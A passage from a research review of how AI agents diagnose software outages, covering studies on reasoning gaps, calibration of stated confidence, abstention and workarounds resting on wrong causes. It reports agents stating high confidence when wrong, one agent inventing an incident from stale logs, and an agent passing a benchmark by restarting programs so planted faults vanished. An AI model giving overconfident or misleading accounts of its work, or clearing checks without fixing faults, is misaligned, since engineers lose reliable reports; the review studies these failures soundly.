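A wrong diagnosis may come from bad reasoning or from evidence that doesn't identify the cause. Gopal and Krishnan tried to separate the two in a July 2026 audit of 70 failures from OpenRCA's Market system. An agent running on GPT-5.2 diagnosed each failure. A second agent on the same model was then told the right answer and searched the available telemetry for a chain of evidence leading to it. It recorded a "Reasoning Gap" if it found one that the first agent had not followed, and "Data Ambiguity" if it found none. It made this judgment separately for the component, the reason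 and the start time.

| Part of the diagnosis | Correct | Reasoning Gap | Data Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Reason | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Start time | 31 | 38 | 1 |

Of the 130 errors, 120 (92%) were Reasoning Gaps and 10 (8%) were Data Ambiguity. Fourteen cases were correct, 28 were Reasoning Gaps throughout, one was Data Ambiguity throughout, and 27 were mixed.

In one of the Reasoning Gaps, the agent correctly observed that a shipping service was reading huge amounts of data from disk, and listed the service as a candidate with the right start time. It then dismissed the shipping service because its problem had started later than another anomaly, and blamed the checkout service instead. The shipping service had read 2,410 MB at the start of the incident, about 155 times as much as the checkout service. The agent had described the larger amount only as "very large",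 so it never compared the two numbers.

The agent's instructions encouraged this mistake by telling it to favour the earliest anomaly. When Gopal and Krishnan deleted that rule and tested the agent on a second Market deployment, it solved 19 of 78 cases instead of 11, and the typical error in its start times fell from 700 seconds to 34. They suggest that the earliest anomaly is often left over from the previous fault. On the first deployment, the median gap between faults was 26.6 minutes, shorter than the 30-minute window each case covered. Their explanation is plausible but untested, and the improvement comes from a single run. Still, the improvement suggests that removing a misleading instruction can help even where Kim and colleagues found that adding good advice did not.

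The 92% probably overstates the share of errors due to bad reasoning, because the auditing agent knew the answer. It could show that the evidence fitted the true cause, but not that rival causes fitted less well. At TELUS, for example, an auditor who knew the cause was an infrastructure fault could easily connect it to the failed address lookup, but a network fault would have produced the same message. Gopal and Krishnan therefore treat their figure for Data Ambiguity as a lower bound. Two reliability engineers checked a sample of 30 verdicts and agreed with the audit about as well as they agreed with each other, but they had also seen the answers.

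### Right answers without the evidence

Agents can also name the right cause without having established it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 754 recorded failures in two applications, the shop OnlineBoutique and the larger train-booking system TrainTicket. The agents queried frozen snapshots of each failure, then named a component and one of 57 fault types. The highest accuracy was 78% on OnlineBoutique and 68% on TrainTicket.

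For each failure, the researchers also specified what evidence would confirm the cause, allowing for different ways to reach it. GPT-5 named the right cause in 68% of cases on each application, but often without having collected complete evidence. This happened in 33.1% of all OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of all TrainTicket cases, which is nearly half of its correct answers on OnlineBoutique and 43% on TrainTicket.

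In one OnlineBoutique case, an agent saw that the slowest tenth of requests to the product catalogue had gone from taking at least 2 milliseconds to at least 4 seconds. It found no relevant errors in the logs and reported that somebody had put an artificial delay in the code. This was correct, because the code contained a three-second pause, but the agent never opened the code to check. A network delay, which was also on the list of fault types, can slow requests without causing errors too.

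Wang and colleagues examined 100 correct but incompletely supported diagnoses from three models. In 73, the agent stopped at a revealing log message or event without tracing it to its source. In another 22, the evidence was ambiguous and the agent guessed. In the remaining five, the agent established the cause by a valid route the researchers had not anticipated.

The published figures also make it possible to work out how often a model was right with and without complete evidence.

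| Model and application | Right when evidence was complete | Right when it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | 61% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B, TrainTicket | 54% | 6% |

An agent that reaches the right answer without the evidence should not report high confidence. When GPT-5 stopped early, it was wrong about half the time, and it had not ruled out the alternatives. If it had reported 90% confidence in all those diagnoses, it would have been badly overconfident, even though many of them were right. Even 50% could be too high in production, where the agent has no list of 57 possible answers to guess from.

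GPT-5's accuracy might not reach 90% even if it collected the remaining evidence, because some of the gap probably exists because easy faults are easier both to confirm and to name. Qwen3-14B's results also show that a model can collect all the evidence and still misinterpret it. In TrainTicket, agents sometimes blamed the services that logged database errors instead of the database those services shared. Agents could also create misleading symptoms themselves. For example, an agent that tests a connection on the wrong port gets a real connection failure, which it may then mistake for part of the incident.

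How the agent organises its work affects how much evidence it collects. Wang and colleagues ran the model GLM-5.1 in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, then in the coding agent Codex, with the same diagnostic tools and the same limit on tool calls. On TrainTicket, switching to Codex raised the share of investigations with complete evidence from 38% to 81%, and accuracy from 55% to 67%. On OnlineBoutique, complete evidence rose from 68% to 83% and accuracy from 81% to 86%. These results support Kim and colleagues' view that agent design matters, but they don't show that it matters more than the model.

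### When the symptoms come and go

These studies don't compare constant and intermittent faults either, so what follows is inference. The closest evidence is that most agents became less accurate when SREGym added temporary disturbances.

Stopping at the first plausible anomaly should be more harmful when the real symptom is often absent. An agent that investigates between bursts of timeouts will find a permanent anomaly, such as a low memory limit, more easily than the fault causing the timeouts.

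Agents may also rule out the true cause too soon. In a frozen snapshot, a connection test gives the same result every time, so an agent can usually move on after one success. But if a faulty network link drops only 5% of requests, one successful test is almost no evidence that the link is sound. As with clean runs after a fix, the agent would need about 60 successful tests in a row to largely rule the link out.

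Anchoring should be harder to correct when failures are intermittent, because an agent can dismiss almost any single contrary result as luck. Suppose an agent blames Tuesday's release for an online shop's timeouts, and the next hundred checkouts on the new version succeed. Those successes would refute the theory if the release were supposed to break every checkout. But only a few checkouts a day time out, so the successes don't rule out the theory or most of its rivals.

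Favouring the earliest anomaly is also riskier when failures recur, because the first anomaly in the agent's data may belong to an earlier episode or to an unrelated problem. Gopal and Krishnan's results with closely spaced faults provide some support for this.

Riddell and colleagues found that repeating steps without progress predicted wrong answers, and Wang and colleagues count repeated queries as redundant, which makes sense when the answer can't change. But when a fault is intermittent, an agent has to run the same check many times to measure the failure rate. If developers train agents to avoid repetition on frozen snapshots, those agents may stop testing too early on live systems.

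## How confident are agents in their diagnoses, and are they right to be?

Agents tend to be more confident than their success rates justify, and their confidence is often a poor guide to which of their answers are right. No published study appears to compare stated confidence with success on faults known to be intermittent, so this conclusion is based on studies of related tasks. The most similar task is diagnosing Wi-Fi failures on real networks, where some faults may have been intermittent. Coding tasks are less similar, because the agent has to write a working program instead of naming a cause, and its success is measured by running tests.

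### Wi-Fi failures diagnosed with 95% confidence

In *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures*, Henry, Pradhan and Popovic (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnose connection problems on company networks. The model read packet captures, which are recordings of the messages between a device and the network. It reported what had gone wrong, which messages showed it, and how confident it was. The 87 captures came from networks where users had reported trouble. Two experts had reviewed 17 of them, and the researchers counted each review separately, which gave 104 cases.

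The model's confidence was exactly 95% in 71% of cases. It was wrong in 16.3% of them, so a constant confidence of 95% would have been too high by about 11 percentage points. That gap is modest, but the confidence values barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC for identifying cases that needed review was 0.57, compared with 0.50 for guessing. An engineer with time to check only a few diagnoses would have gained little by starting with the least confident ones. When a stronger model, Claude Opus, merged the drafts with the experts' notes, its confidence was exactly 95% in 86% of cases.

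The 16.3% figure is probably too low. Henry and colleagues scored the answers by which messages the model picked out, and left it to future work to check the causes it stated. Sonnet and Opus had also helped write the reference answers. All 104 cases contained a confirmed failure, yet the model reported no problem in 18 of them and insufficient evidence in another four. In six of those 22 cases, it got full marks for finding the relevant messages even though it missed the failure they showed. If all 22 count as wrong, the success rate is 79% and the gap is about 16 points.

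Some of the model's mistakes came from gaps in the recordings. A device joining a protected Wi-Fi network exchanges four messages with the access point. One recording stopped after the second message, so the expert called it inconclusive, but the model concluded that the access point had rejected the device's password. Another recording lacked the third message but included the fourth, so the exchange had succeeded and the recorder had missed a message. The model described the missing message as if it were there on one attempt, and on another it identified the gap but concluded that the exchange had failed.

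Telemetry from intermittent failures often has gaps like these, so the same mistakes seem likely when agents diagnose them. But the researchers don't report which of the Wi-Fi failures were intermittent, and Sonnet 4.5 is much less capable than the models of late 2026.

### Coding tasks: confidence before, during and after the work

The most detailed measurements of agents' confidence come from programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models each attempt 100 tasks picked at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changing 107 lines of code on average, usually across several files. A second agent running on the same model then estimated the probability that each attempt would succeed.

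The researchers collected these estimates at three stages. Before the work began, the estimating agent could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run or change anything. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Afterwards, it read the finished patch (the set of changes to the code) and could explore the altered program but couldn't see the test results. The table gives the average estimate at each stage.

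| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% of the steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Estimate after seeing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Gemini had the widest gap between its confidence and its results. It solved 22% of the tasks, but its average estimate of its chance of success was 99% before the work and 77% after it. Across all models and methods, agents put their chance of success at 70% or higher in 62% of the attempts that failed, but below 30% in only 11% of the attempts that succeeded.

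Anyone using these estimates as probabilities would have done better to assume even odds every time. That would have given a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), while the best score for any model, before or after the work, was 0.33.

Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable either. Before starting work, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. An engineer may therefore learn very little from three agents agreeing that a repair will work.

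Favouritism towards their own work can't explain most of models' overconfidence. In a small test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini were both overconfident about their own patches and each other's. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated its own 19 points lower than GPT-5.2-Codex's.

### Why seeing the finished work may not help

All three models' estimates were slightly worse at separating successes from failures when the agent had read the patch than when it had read only the task, even though the patch gave it more information. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude.

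Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a sensible-looking patch anchors the reviewer. An agent that has only the task must think about what makes it hard, while an agent that also has the patch can look for reasons to approve it. In one task, which was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent gave a 45% chance of success before the work began because the programmer would need to know the exact name of an internal setting and had no reference for it. The reviewing agent read a tidy patch, called its logic sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

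The differences are too small to establish that reading the patch does harm. Claude's 95% confidence interval is 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it, and the intervals for GPT-5.2-Codex overlap even more. None of the three differences is statistically significant on its own. All three are in the same direction, but if reading the patch had no effect, that would still happen by chance about one time in eight, and more often here because the models worked on the same 100 tasks. It is safer to conclude that seeing the finished work gave the agents no measurable advantage.

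Some of the estimates made during the work were closer to the actual success rate, but they were not much better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones. As the work progressed, GPT-5.2-Codex became less confident on 71% of tasks and Claude on 97%. Confidence fell by similar amounts on successful and failed attempts, and Claude's fell further on successful ones (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). By the last checkpoint, Claude's average estimate was 17%, below its true success rate, and its AUROC was 0.52. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the last.

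Given these figures, an agent's growing doubt is hard to interpret. If an agent investigating the shop's timeouts lowers its confidence from 80% to 50% halfway through, the investigation may be going badly, or the agent may become less confident in every long investigation.

### How far the coding results apply to diagnosis

Confidence that a patch works is different from confidence that the diagnosis is right. A patch based on a correct diagnosis can fail because the programmer forgot a special case. A patch can also pass its tests while hiding the fault. The success rates in the coding study therefore don't measure the accuracy of diagnoses.

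Calibration also depends on how hard the problems are. In SREGym, Claude Code correctly diagnosed 73% of all the undisturbed problems but only 38% of those with new kinds of faults. If it had stated 75% confidence in every diagnosis, it would have been nearly calibrated overall but overconfident by about 37 points on the new kinds of faults and by 75 points on the failing disk, which it misdiagnosed in every attempt. Intermittent faults are probably among the harder problems, so an agent calibrated on easier ones would be overconfident about them.

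Agents are overconfident on other tasks too. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of prompting agents for their confidence, and all three produced numbers above the success rate. The paper suggests that an agent which has committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. The numbers were still useful for ranking answers, so an agent's confidence can help separate right answers from wrong ones even when it is too high. Lin and colleagues describe the wider evidence on language models' calibration as mixed.

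*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested whether models could tell if one variable directly causes another. The models' stated confidence could bunch within a narrow, high range, partly because most pairs of variables had no direct link, so "no" was usually the right answer. Confidence that bunches near the overall success rate can produce a low calibration error even if it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as with the agent that always said 60%.

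Noisy evidence may make self-assessment even harder. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read a finished data analysis and estimated how often a rerun with slightly different but reasonable choices would reach a more positive conclusion. Its estimates correlated with the actual reruns at 0.34 when the data contained a real pattern and at 0.18 when they contained none. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70 out of 100, so this agent was hedging rather than overconfident. A short record of random timeouts resembles the data with no pattern. Two investigations of that record could easily blame different causes, and an agent that had done one of them might not realise this.

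Newer models still give confident wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories in September, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions that they had to research with tools. Under a provisional scoring that used adjudicated answers, about half of the wrong answers in the condition with buried evidence had a stated confidence above 80%. This share depended heavily on the scoring, but every scoring left a substantial number of confident wrong answers. The models may well have made fewer mistakes than their predecessors, but they often stated high confidence when they were wrong, which gave the reader no warning.

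### Can agents tell when the evidence is insufficient?

A calibrated agent should sometimes decline to name a cause. This is hard to test with real incidents because nobody can be sure that the evidence fits more than one explanation. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) solves this problem by constructing pairs of failures that have different causes but identical visible evidence.

The failures occur in simulated AI workflows that update tickets, documents or orders. Suppose the workflow must update order A, but an early component chooses a reference that points to order B. Nothing looks wrong at first. Several steps later, another component looks up the reference, the workflow updates order B, and a final check reports the mismatch. The model has to identify which component chose the wrong reference and at which step. The benchmark contains 216 of these failures and 96 runs without a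 fault.

Five models first received the complete record of each run, and all detected nearly every failure. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each found the exact step in 97% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 90%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 85% and Qwen 3.7 Max in 34%.

Zhu and Pu then removed most of the content and left only basic fields that common telemetry formats can represent, such as each step's type and status. The models still detected nearly every failure, but none found the right step in more than 0.5% of cases. Although they could have declined to answer, in 98 to 99% of their answers they blamed the step where the wrong record changed, which was the most visible symptom.

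The test of abstention used 72 pairs of failures. A different component had made the wrong choice in each failure of a pair, but the researchers hid the details that distinguished the two, so the models received identical inputs for both. They told the models to report insufficient evidence whenever the record did not support a single origin. When the record contained very little detail, none of the models' valid answers named an origin. When it contained plenty of detail but lacked the deciding evidence, the results varied widely.

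| Model | Named an origin without sufficient evidence | The same, when told to rule out alternatives | Abstained despite sufficient evidence | The same, when told to rule out alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

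The two inputs in a pair are identical, so a model that names an origin for both can expect to be right at most half the time, and 90% confidence cannot be justified. Yet two of the models named an origin every time, and GPT-5.5 usually did. The extra detail made the record look complete, but it described what happened after the wrong choice and did not narrow down the cause.

Abstaining more often isn't always an improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol named far fewer unsupported origins than GPT-5.5, but it also abstained on about a quarter of the cases it had enough evidence to solve. Telling it to rule out the alternatives made it more cautious whether or not the evidence was sufficient. Its combined score for correct origins and correct abstentions rose only from 74.7% to 75.7%, while GPT-5.5's rose from 74.1% to 86.1%. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 97.0%, so at least one recent model can usually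 recognise when this kind of evidence is insufficient.

The result may not carry over to production failures. The benchmark uses one artificial family of faults, gives the models a list of possible origins, and reminds them that they may abstain. It also records only whether a model abstained, not how confident it was in its answers. An engineer at the shop would probably ask "why did checkout time out?", which invites the agent to name a cause. The shop's telemetry could easily resemble the harder condition, with thousands of lines about slow requests and none about the leaked connections.

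The problem extends beyond diagnosis. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets of questions that a model should sometimes decline to answer. Zhu and Pu report that it covers questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective answers and outdated information, and that 20 leading models often failed to abstain. Those questions are unanswerable mostly because of how they were asked or because nobody knows the answer. In an ambiguous diagnosis, the question is clear and has an answer, but the agent hasn't collected the evidence to identify it. An agent could therefore score better on AbstentionBench and still name causes too readily.

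Agents can also miss evidence they cannot access. *ARGUS* (Senja, Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes a diagnostic assistant for Kubernetes running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one real incident, the assistant correctly reported that a job had failed because it could not download its software image. A clean-up policy on the company's cloud account had deleted the image, but the assistant had no access to that account. Its report did not indicate that the explanation was incomplete. An agent in that position could justifiably be confident about the failed download but not about the root cause, and a single confidence value would not distinguish between the two.

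### An explanation for an incident that wasn't happening

An agent may also diagnose a failure that isn't happening. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, told agents that a healthy demonstration shop had a high rate of checkout errors and asked for the root cause. Codex, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini, found old messages about refused connections in the checkout logs, linked them to a restart of the product catalogue 74 minutes earlier, and presented the restart as the cause of the current incident.

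The researchers work for Causely, which sells software that gives agents a map of likely causes, and their study recommends it. Without the software, Codex invented incidents on two of three questions, which the researchers report as a rate of 67%. With it, Codex invented incidents on one of the three. Claude Code invented none in either condition. The study shows that agents can make this mistake, but three questions are too few to estimate how often.

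The question contained a false statement, and many people would also start by believing a colleague who reported an alert. Codex could have checked the current error rate before looking for a cause, but when a failure is intermittent, a normal rate might wrongly suggest that nothing had failed. The restart and the refused connections were both real, and the same explanation might have been right if customers had complained about errors an hour earlier. The agent has to establish when the reported errors occurred and whether its evidence comes from the same period.

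### What engineers make of an agent's confidence

Confidence values are useful only if engineers can interpret them. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Westermo, a Swedish network equipment maker that tests its devices every night. The researchers built two diagnostic systems on GPT-5.4, one with a single agent and one that divided the work among several. Each report the systems produced gave a root cause, the system's confidence in it, the evidence, the reasoning and suggested next steps.

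Six of the company's staff, from test developers to a project manager, judged reports on two real test failures. They found the confidence value difficult to interpret, though they wanted low or medium values to appear early in the report. They valued the log extracts more, because these gave them somewhere to start even when they rejected the proposed cause. They also worried that a wrong report could mislead them. One participant said that if an agent described something as normal, "you might not even think about looking there".

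The study can't show whether the confidence was justified, because nobody had independently established the true cause of either failure. The staff could judge only whether a diagnosis seemed correct. They rated the single agent's report higher for the first failure and the other system's report higher for the second.

The researchers also ran each system 30 times on each failure and used the resulting 120 reports to measure speed, cost and how often the systems repeated the same conclusion. The single agent was more consistent, but as Jansson and colleagues point out, a system can repeat the same wrong conclusion. Even if the causes were known, 120 reports about two failures would provide little evidence about calibration, because they would all be checked against the same two answers. The repeated runs analysed the same stored logs without rerunning the tests, and the researchers do not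 say whether either failure was intermittent.

Senja and colleagues stopped asking the model in ARGUS for its confidence because, in a prototype, they found its numbers uncalibrated and inconsistent when they repeated the same scenario, although they published no measurements. They replaced the numbers with a label calculated from the share of the agent's data requests that succeeded and how many kinds of background material, such as past incidents, it had found. The label describes how well the search for evidence went, not the probability that the diagnosis is right, which PACE-LM tried to estimate.

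ARGUS broadly identified the cause of all ten faults that the researchers planted, but the final review marked two of its diagnoses as only partly correct. Under the published rules, seven diagnoses, including both partly correct ones, get the confidence label "very high", and the other three get "high". Ten cases are too few to show that the label is misleading in general. But an agent that asks for the wrong things and retrieves all of them would still get a high confidence label.

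Of the six engineers who read the reports, two found the label useful, and three either ignored it under pressure or thought it harmful. One feared that showing high confidence too early would send the team in the wrong direction. According to Senja and colleagues, the engineers disagreed because the label measured the quality of the evidence, while those who dismissed it wanted to know whether the diagnosis was right.

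None of these studies asked engineers to put a probability on their own diagnoses, so they don't show whether engineers are any better calibrated than agents. The Wi-Fi study comes closest, because experts diagnosed the same captures as the model. The experts picked out 92% of the decisive messages on average, compared with 67% for the model, but their notes contained no confidence values to compare with the model's 95%.

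The ARGUS study suggests that people can be too generous when judging an agent's report. Two raters independently marked each report for correctness, evidence and usefulness. Both gave full marks on four points that a practising engineer later marked down. In one case, the agent had named the failing component but missed a reference to a configuration file. In another, it had recommended a command for the wrong software registry. Agreement between the two raters was therefore weak evidence that a report was right, as was agreement between three models in the coding study.

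## What can go wrong when a workaround rests on a wrong cause?

A workaround based on a wrong diagnosis can restore service without fixing the fault. The recovery makes the diagnosis look right, and the failure may return after everyone has stopped looking for its cause. Acting on an uncertain diagnosis is still often sensible, depending on the consequences of a mistake. Overconfidence does the most damage when those consequences are serious.

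### Repairs that worked after a wrong diagnosis

In SREGym, agents attempt a repair after each diagnosis, and Clark and colleagues compared how often repairs worked after right and wrong diagnoses. The table covers the runs without added disturbances, and its last column is calculated from the published success rates.

| Agent and model | Repair worked after a right diagnosis | Repair worked after a wrong diagnosis | Share of working repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis |
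|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 62% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 54% | 20% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76% | 35% | 16% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 22% | 32% |

Repairs worked more often when the diagnosis was right, though probably in part because some faults are easier both to diagnose and to repair. A working repair is only weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. Claude Code's diagnosis was right in 73% of all these runs and in 80% of the runs where its repair worked. If it had raised its confidence to 95% after each working repair, it would have been overconfident by about 15 points.

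Clark and colleagues give two explanations for the repairs that worked after a wrong diagnosis. Some agents applied a generic remedy for a familiar symptom, and it happened to work. Others noticed that the failure continued, formed a new theory and tried again. Those agents may have understood the fault by the end, but SREGym had already scored their first answer.

Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 showed the clearest sign of such correction. After a wrong diagnosis, it made 3.82 repair attempts on average, compared with 1.88 after a right one, and inspected the system about four times as much. With disturbances added, the difference in repair attempts almost vanished (1.61 against 1.55), and its success rate after a wrong diagnosis fell from 62% to 44%. Stratus often ran out of time in those runs, which may be why it made so few attempts.

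An agent can correct itself in this way only if the failure keeps happening. Suppose an agent makes a useless change to the online shop, where checkout times out five times a day at random moments. If it then watches for ten minutes, it has a 97% chance of seeing no timeouts. In that case it would have no reason to try another fix, so intermittent failures should make self-correction rarer.

SREGym also counts a repair as successful only if the fault is gone and the system is healthy, so a workaround that only hides the fault should fail. In production, people may check only that customers can place orders again, so apparent recoveries after a wrong diagnosis are probably more common than in the table.

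### Restarting until the alert clears

On ITBench, an older benchmark, a generic remedy can easily pass for a repair. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested their agent, Stratus, on the benchmark's 18 repair problems. In eight of them, the agent found that it could succeed by restarting the failing programs one by one. The faults did not come back because the software that planted them did not recognise a program after a restart.

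Stratus solved nine of the 18 problems when it ran on GPT-4o, so restarts may account for most of that score. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may fail in real systems, especially when the cause is a wrong setting or defective hardware, because those faults remain after a restart. Clark and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Stratus, later called the eight problems a flaw in ITBench because an agent could clear the alert without fixing the defect.

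Restarts are a common remedy in SREGym too. A command that restarts applications made up 29 to 40% of the changes Claude Code and Codex made to the system, more than any other command.

Stratus considers its work finished when the original alert has cleared, customers' requests succeed and every component looks healthy. Chen and colleagues combine these three checks because each covers only part of the system's condition. Together they are a reasonable test for a fault that is always active, but the shop would pass all three for most of the day even if its leak had not been fixed.

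### The fault stays, and the evidence may go

The most direct harm is that the fault remains while the agent works on the wrong fix. For example, the SREGym agent that blamed a non-existent network rule tried to fix that rule and never restarted the programs, though a restart could have cleared the overload.

Palcuie describes a similar mistake with Anthropic's service. The servers that run Claude save intermediate results in a cache to avoid processing the same text again. When the cache breaks, they have to redo a lot of work. On Palcuie's graphs, the number of requests roughly doubles when errors appear. Whenever Palcuie showed Claude such a graph, Claude concluded that demand had grown and recommended more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times.

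Extra servers might absorb some of the repeated work and reduce the errors, but the cache would still be broken. This workaround is hypothetical, since Palcuie does not describe anyone buying servers on this advice. The bad advice is documented, however, and Palcuie says that new team members are immediately swayed by it.

A restart can also destroy evidence, such as the shop's leaked connections. Some logs may disappear too, unless another system has stored them. This harm is an inference from what restarts do, and none of the experiments described here measured how often a restart removes the evidence an agent needs.

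### A quiet week that proves nothing

Suppose the agent still blames Tuesday's release for the shop's timeouts, and an engineer rolls it back on Friday. The sale ends that night, so the bursts of orders stop. Checkout works all weekend, and the team credits the rollback. But checkout was just as likely to work that weekend if the release was harmless, so the result should not have changed anyone's confidence that the release was the cause. The cancellation code still leaks connections, and the timeouts will return with the next sale.

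People tend to act when an intermittent failure is at its worst. Because of regression to the mean, the failure will probably become less frequent afterward even if the remedy does nothing, so almost any remedy looks useful. Microsoft's developers may have been misled this way when they lengthened the waits in flaky tests. This report can only infer the harm from agents' workarounds, because no study cited here follows one for weeks to see whether the failure returns.

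The mistaken rollback also removes whatever was useful in Tuesday's release, and the shop's developers may spend days looking for a slow piece of checkout code that doesn't exist. If the timeouts return a month later, the engineers may wrongly rule out the leak. They believe the rollback removed the original cause, so they look for something that changed afterward, but the leak was there before the rollback.

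### Wrong causes in the records

After an incident, engineers usually write a postmortem, a report on what happened and why. Palcuie finds Claude useful for the tedious parts of this work, such as assembling a timeline, but says it settles on one root cause too quickly. Its drafts are readable and convincing, and Palcuie reports seeing a "loss of truth" when unchecked drafts spread through a company.

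Later agents may read those documents. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product. The team regards its years of operating instructions and post-incident notes as useful context for the agent. Giving the agent these documents is sensible if they are accurate.

An error in the records can distort an agent's starting probabilities. At the company that makes twelve changes a day, a failure within an hour of a change should raise the probability that the change caused it from 30% to 41%. Suppose earlier agents blamed recent changes too readily, so the company's postmortems attribute 60% of failures to them. An agent that starts from 60% will reach 71% on the same evidence. If it blames the change and writes another postmortem, the next agent will start from a slightly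 higher figure. Postmortems that repeat this bias are much weaker evidence than the same number of confirmed causes.

There is some evidence for each half of this loop. Palcuie saw unchecked postmortems spread, and in an Amazon incident described below, an agent gave bad advice based on an outdated internal document. But neither account shows a wrong diagnosis passing from one agent's report into the records and then into another agent's answer, so the complete loop remains an inference.

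### When retries keep an outage going

A workaround can also create a new way for the system to fail. Suppose an agent decides that the shop's timeouts come from an unreliable network and tells the checkout page to retry any request that times out. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of failing, a single retry cuts the failures that customers see from 5% to 0.25% and adds only 5% more traffic, so the change looks like a good fix.

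The danger comes when many requests fail at once. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* gives a formula for the extra load. If each attempt fails with probability p and a program retries up to n times, the average number of attempts per request is

1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ = (1 − pⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − p)

In SREGym's retry problem, 3,000 requests arrive each second, and the program can retry each one up to 30 times. It retries only when the previous attempt fails. The table applies the formula from *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) to those settings.

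| Chance that an attempt fails | Average attempts per request | Attempts per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 3,160 |
| 50% | 2 | 6,000 |
| 90% | 9.6 | 28,900 |
| 99% | 26.8 | 80,300 |
| 100% | 31 | 93,000 |

If every attempt times out, each request produces one original attempt and 30 retries, so 3,000 requests a second become 3,000 × 31 = 93,000 attempts a second. That load slows the servers and causes more timeouts, so the failure can become metastable, meaning it continues after its trigger is gone.

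Retries multiply when one service calls another. If three services in a chain each allow three retries and every attempt fails, one customer request can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts at the last service.

A short trial may not reveal the problem. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) models a system with retries. The system runs normally under steady traffic and recovers from a small surge, but a larger surge leaves it congested even after traffic returns to normal. An agent that added retries and then observed the system only under steady traffic or a small surge would see only the benefit.

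Retries are still a good remedy for many brief faults. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls them excellent and says that they rarely sustain an outage. When they do, the outage can be serious. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, in which retries helped to sustain more than half. The study covered only metastable failures, so the figure does not show how often a retry policy causes trouble.

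The same paper lists a networking outage at Microsoft Azure in early 2025 that was set off by a configuration change, lasted about 50 hours and involved cascading retry storms. Retries made the outage worse, but nothing indicates that anyone had added them because of a wrong diagnosis. Programmers often include retries as a routine precaution.

To diagnose such an outage correctly, an agent has to look beyond the event that started it. Brooker (2021) quotes researchers who consider the feedback loop to be the root cause, because many different triggers can start the same loop. According to *Metastable failures in the wild* (2023), a summary of the study of 22 failures, load spikes were the trigger in about 35% of cases, while faulty deployments and hidden bugs accounted for 45%. An agent that blames a load spike may be right about the trigger and still leave the system open to the same failure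 after a bad deployment.

Engineers can break the loop by turning away some requests, changing the retry policy or restarting the overloaded programs. So a restart may be the right remedy for a metastable failure even if the agent chose it for the wrong reason. But another surge could start the loop again unless somebody also changes the retry policy or adds spare capacity.

### Has an agent's wrong diagnosis caused an outage?

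The nearest public example from 2026 is at Amazon. In March, the company said that one of several recent incidents on its shopping site or app involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the incident to user error and to systems that let the error spread too widely, and says none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

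*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's site had four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which locked shoppers out of checkout, account information and prices for six hours. Amazon does not say which incident followed the bad advice, or whether the engineer was investigating a failure when the tool gave it, so the advice may have been an ordinary instruction rather than a diagnosis. Amazon's account is also disputed, because Roytburg cites reports that an internal document named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a wider pattern of incidents until somebody deleted the reference.

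In other cases the agent acted directly, but the problem does not seem to have been a wrong diagnosis:

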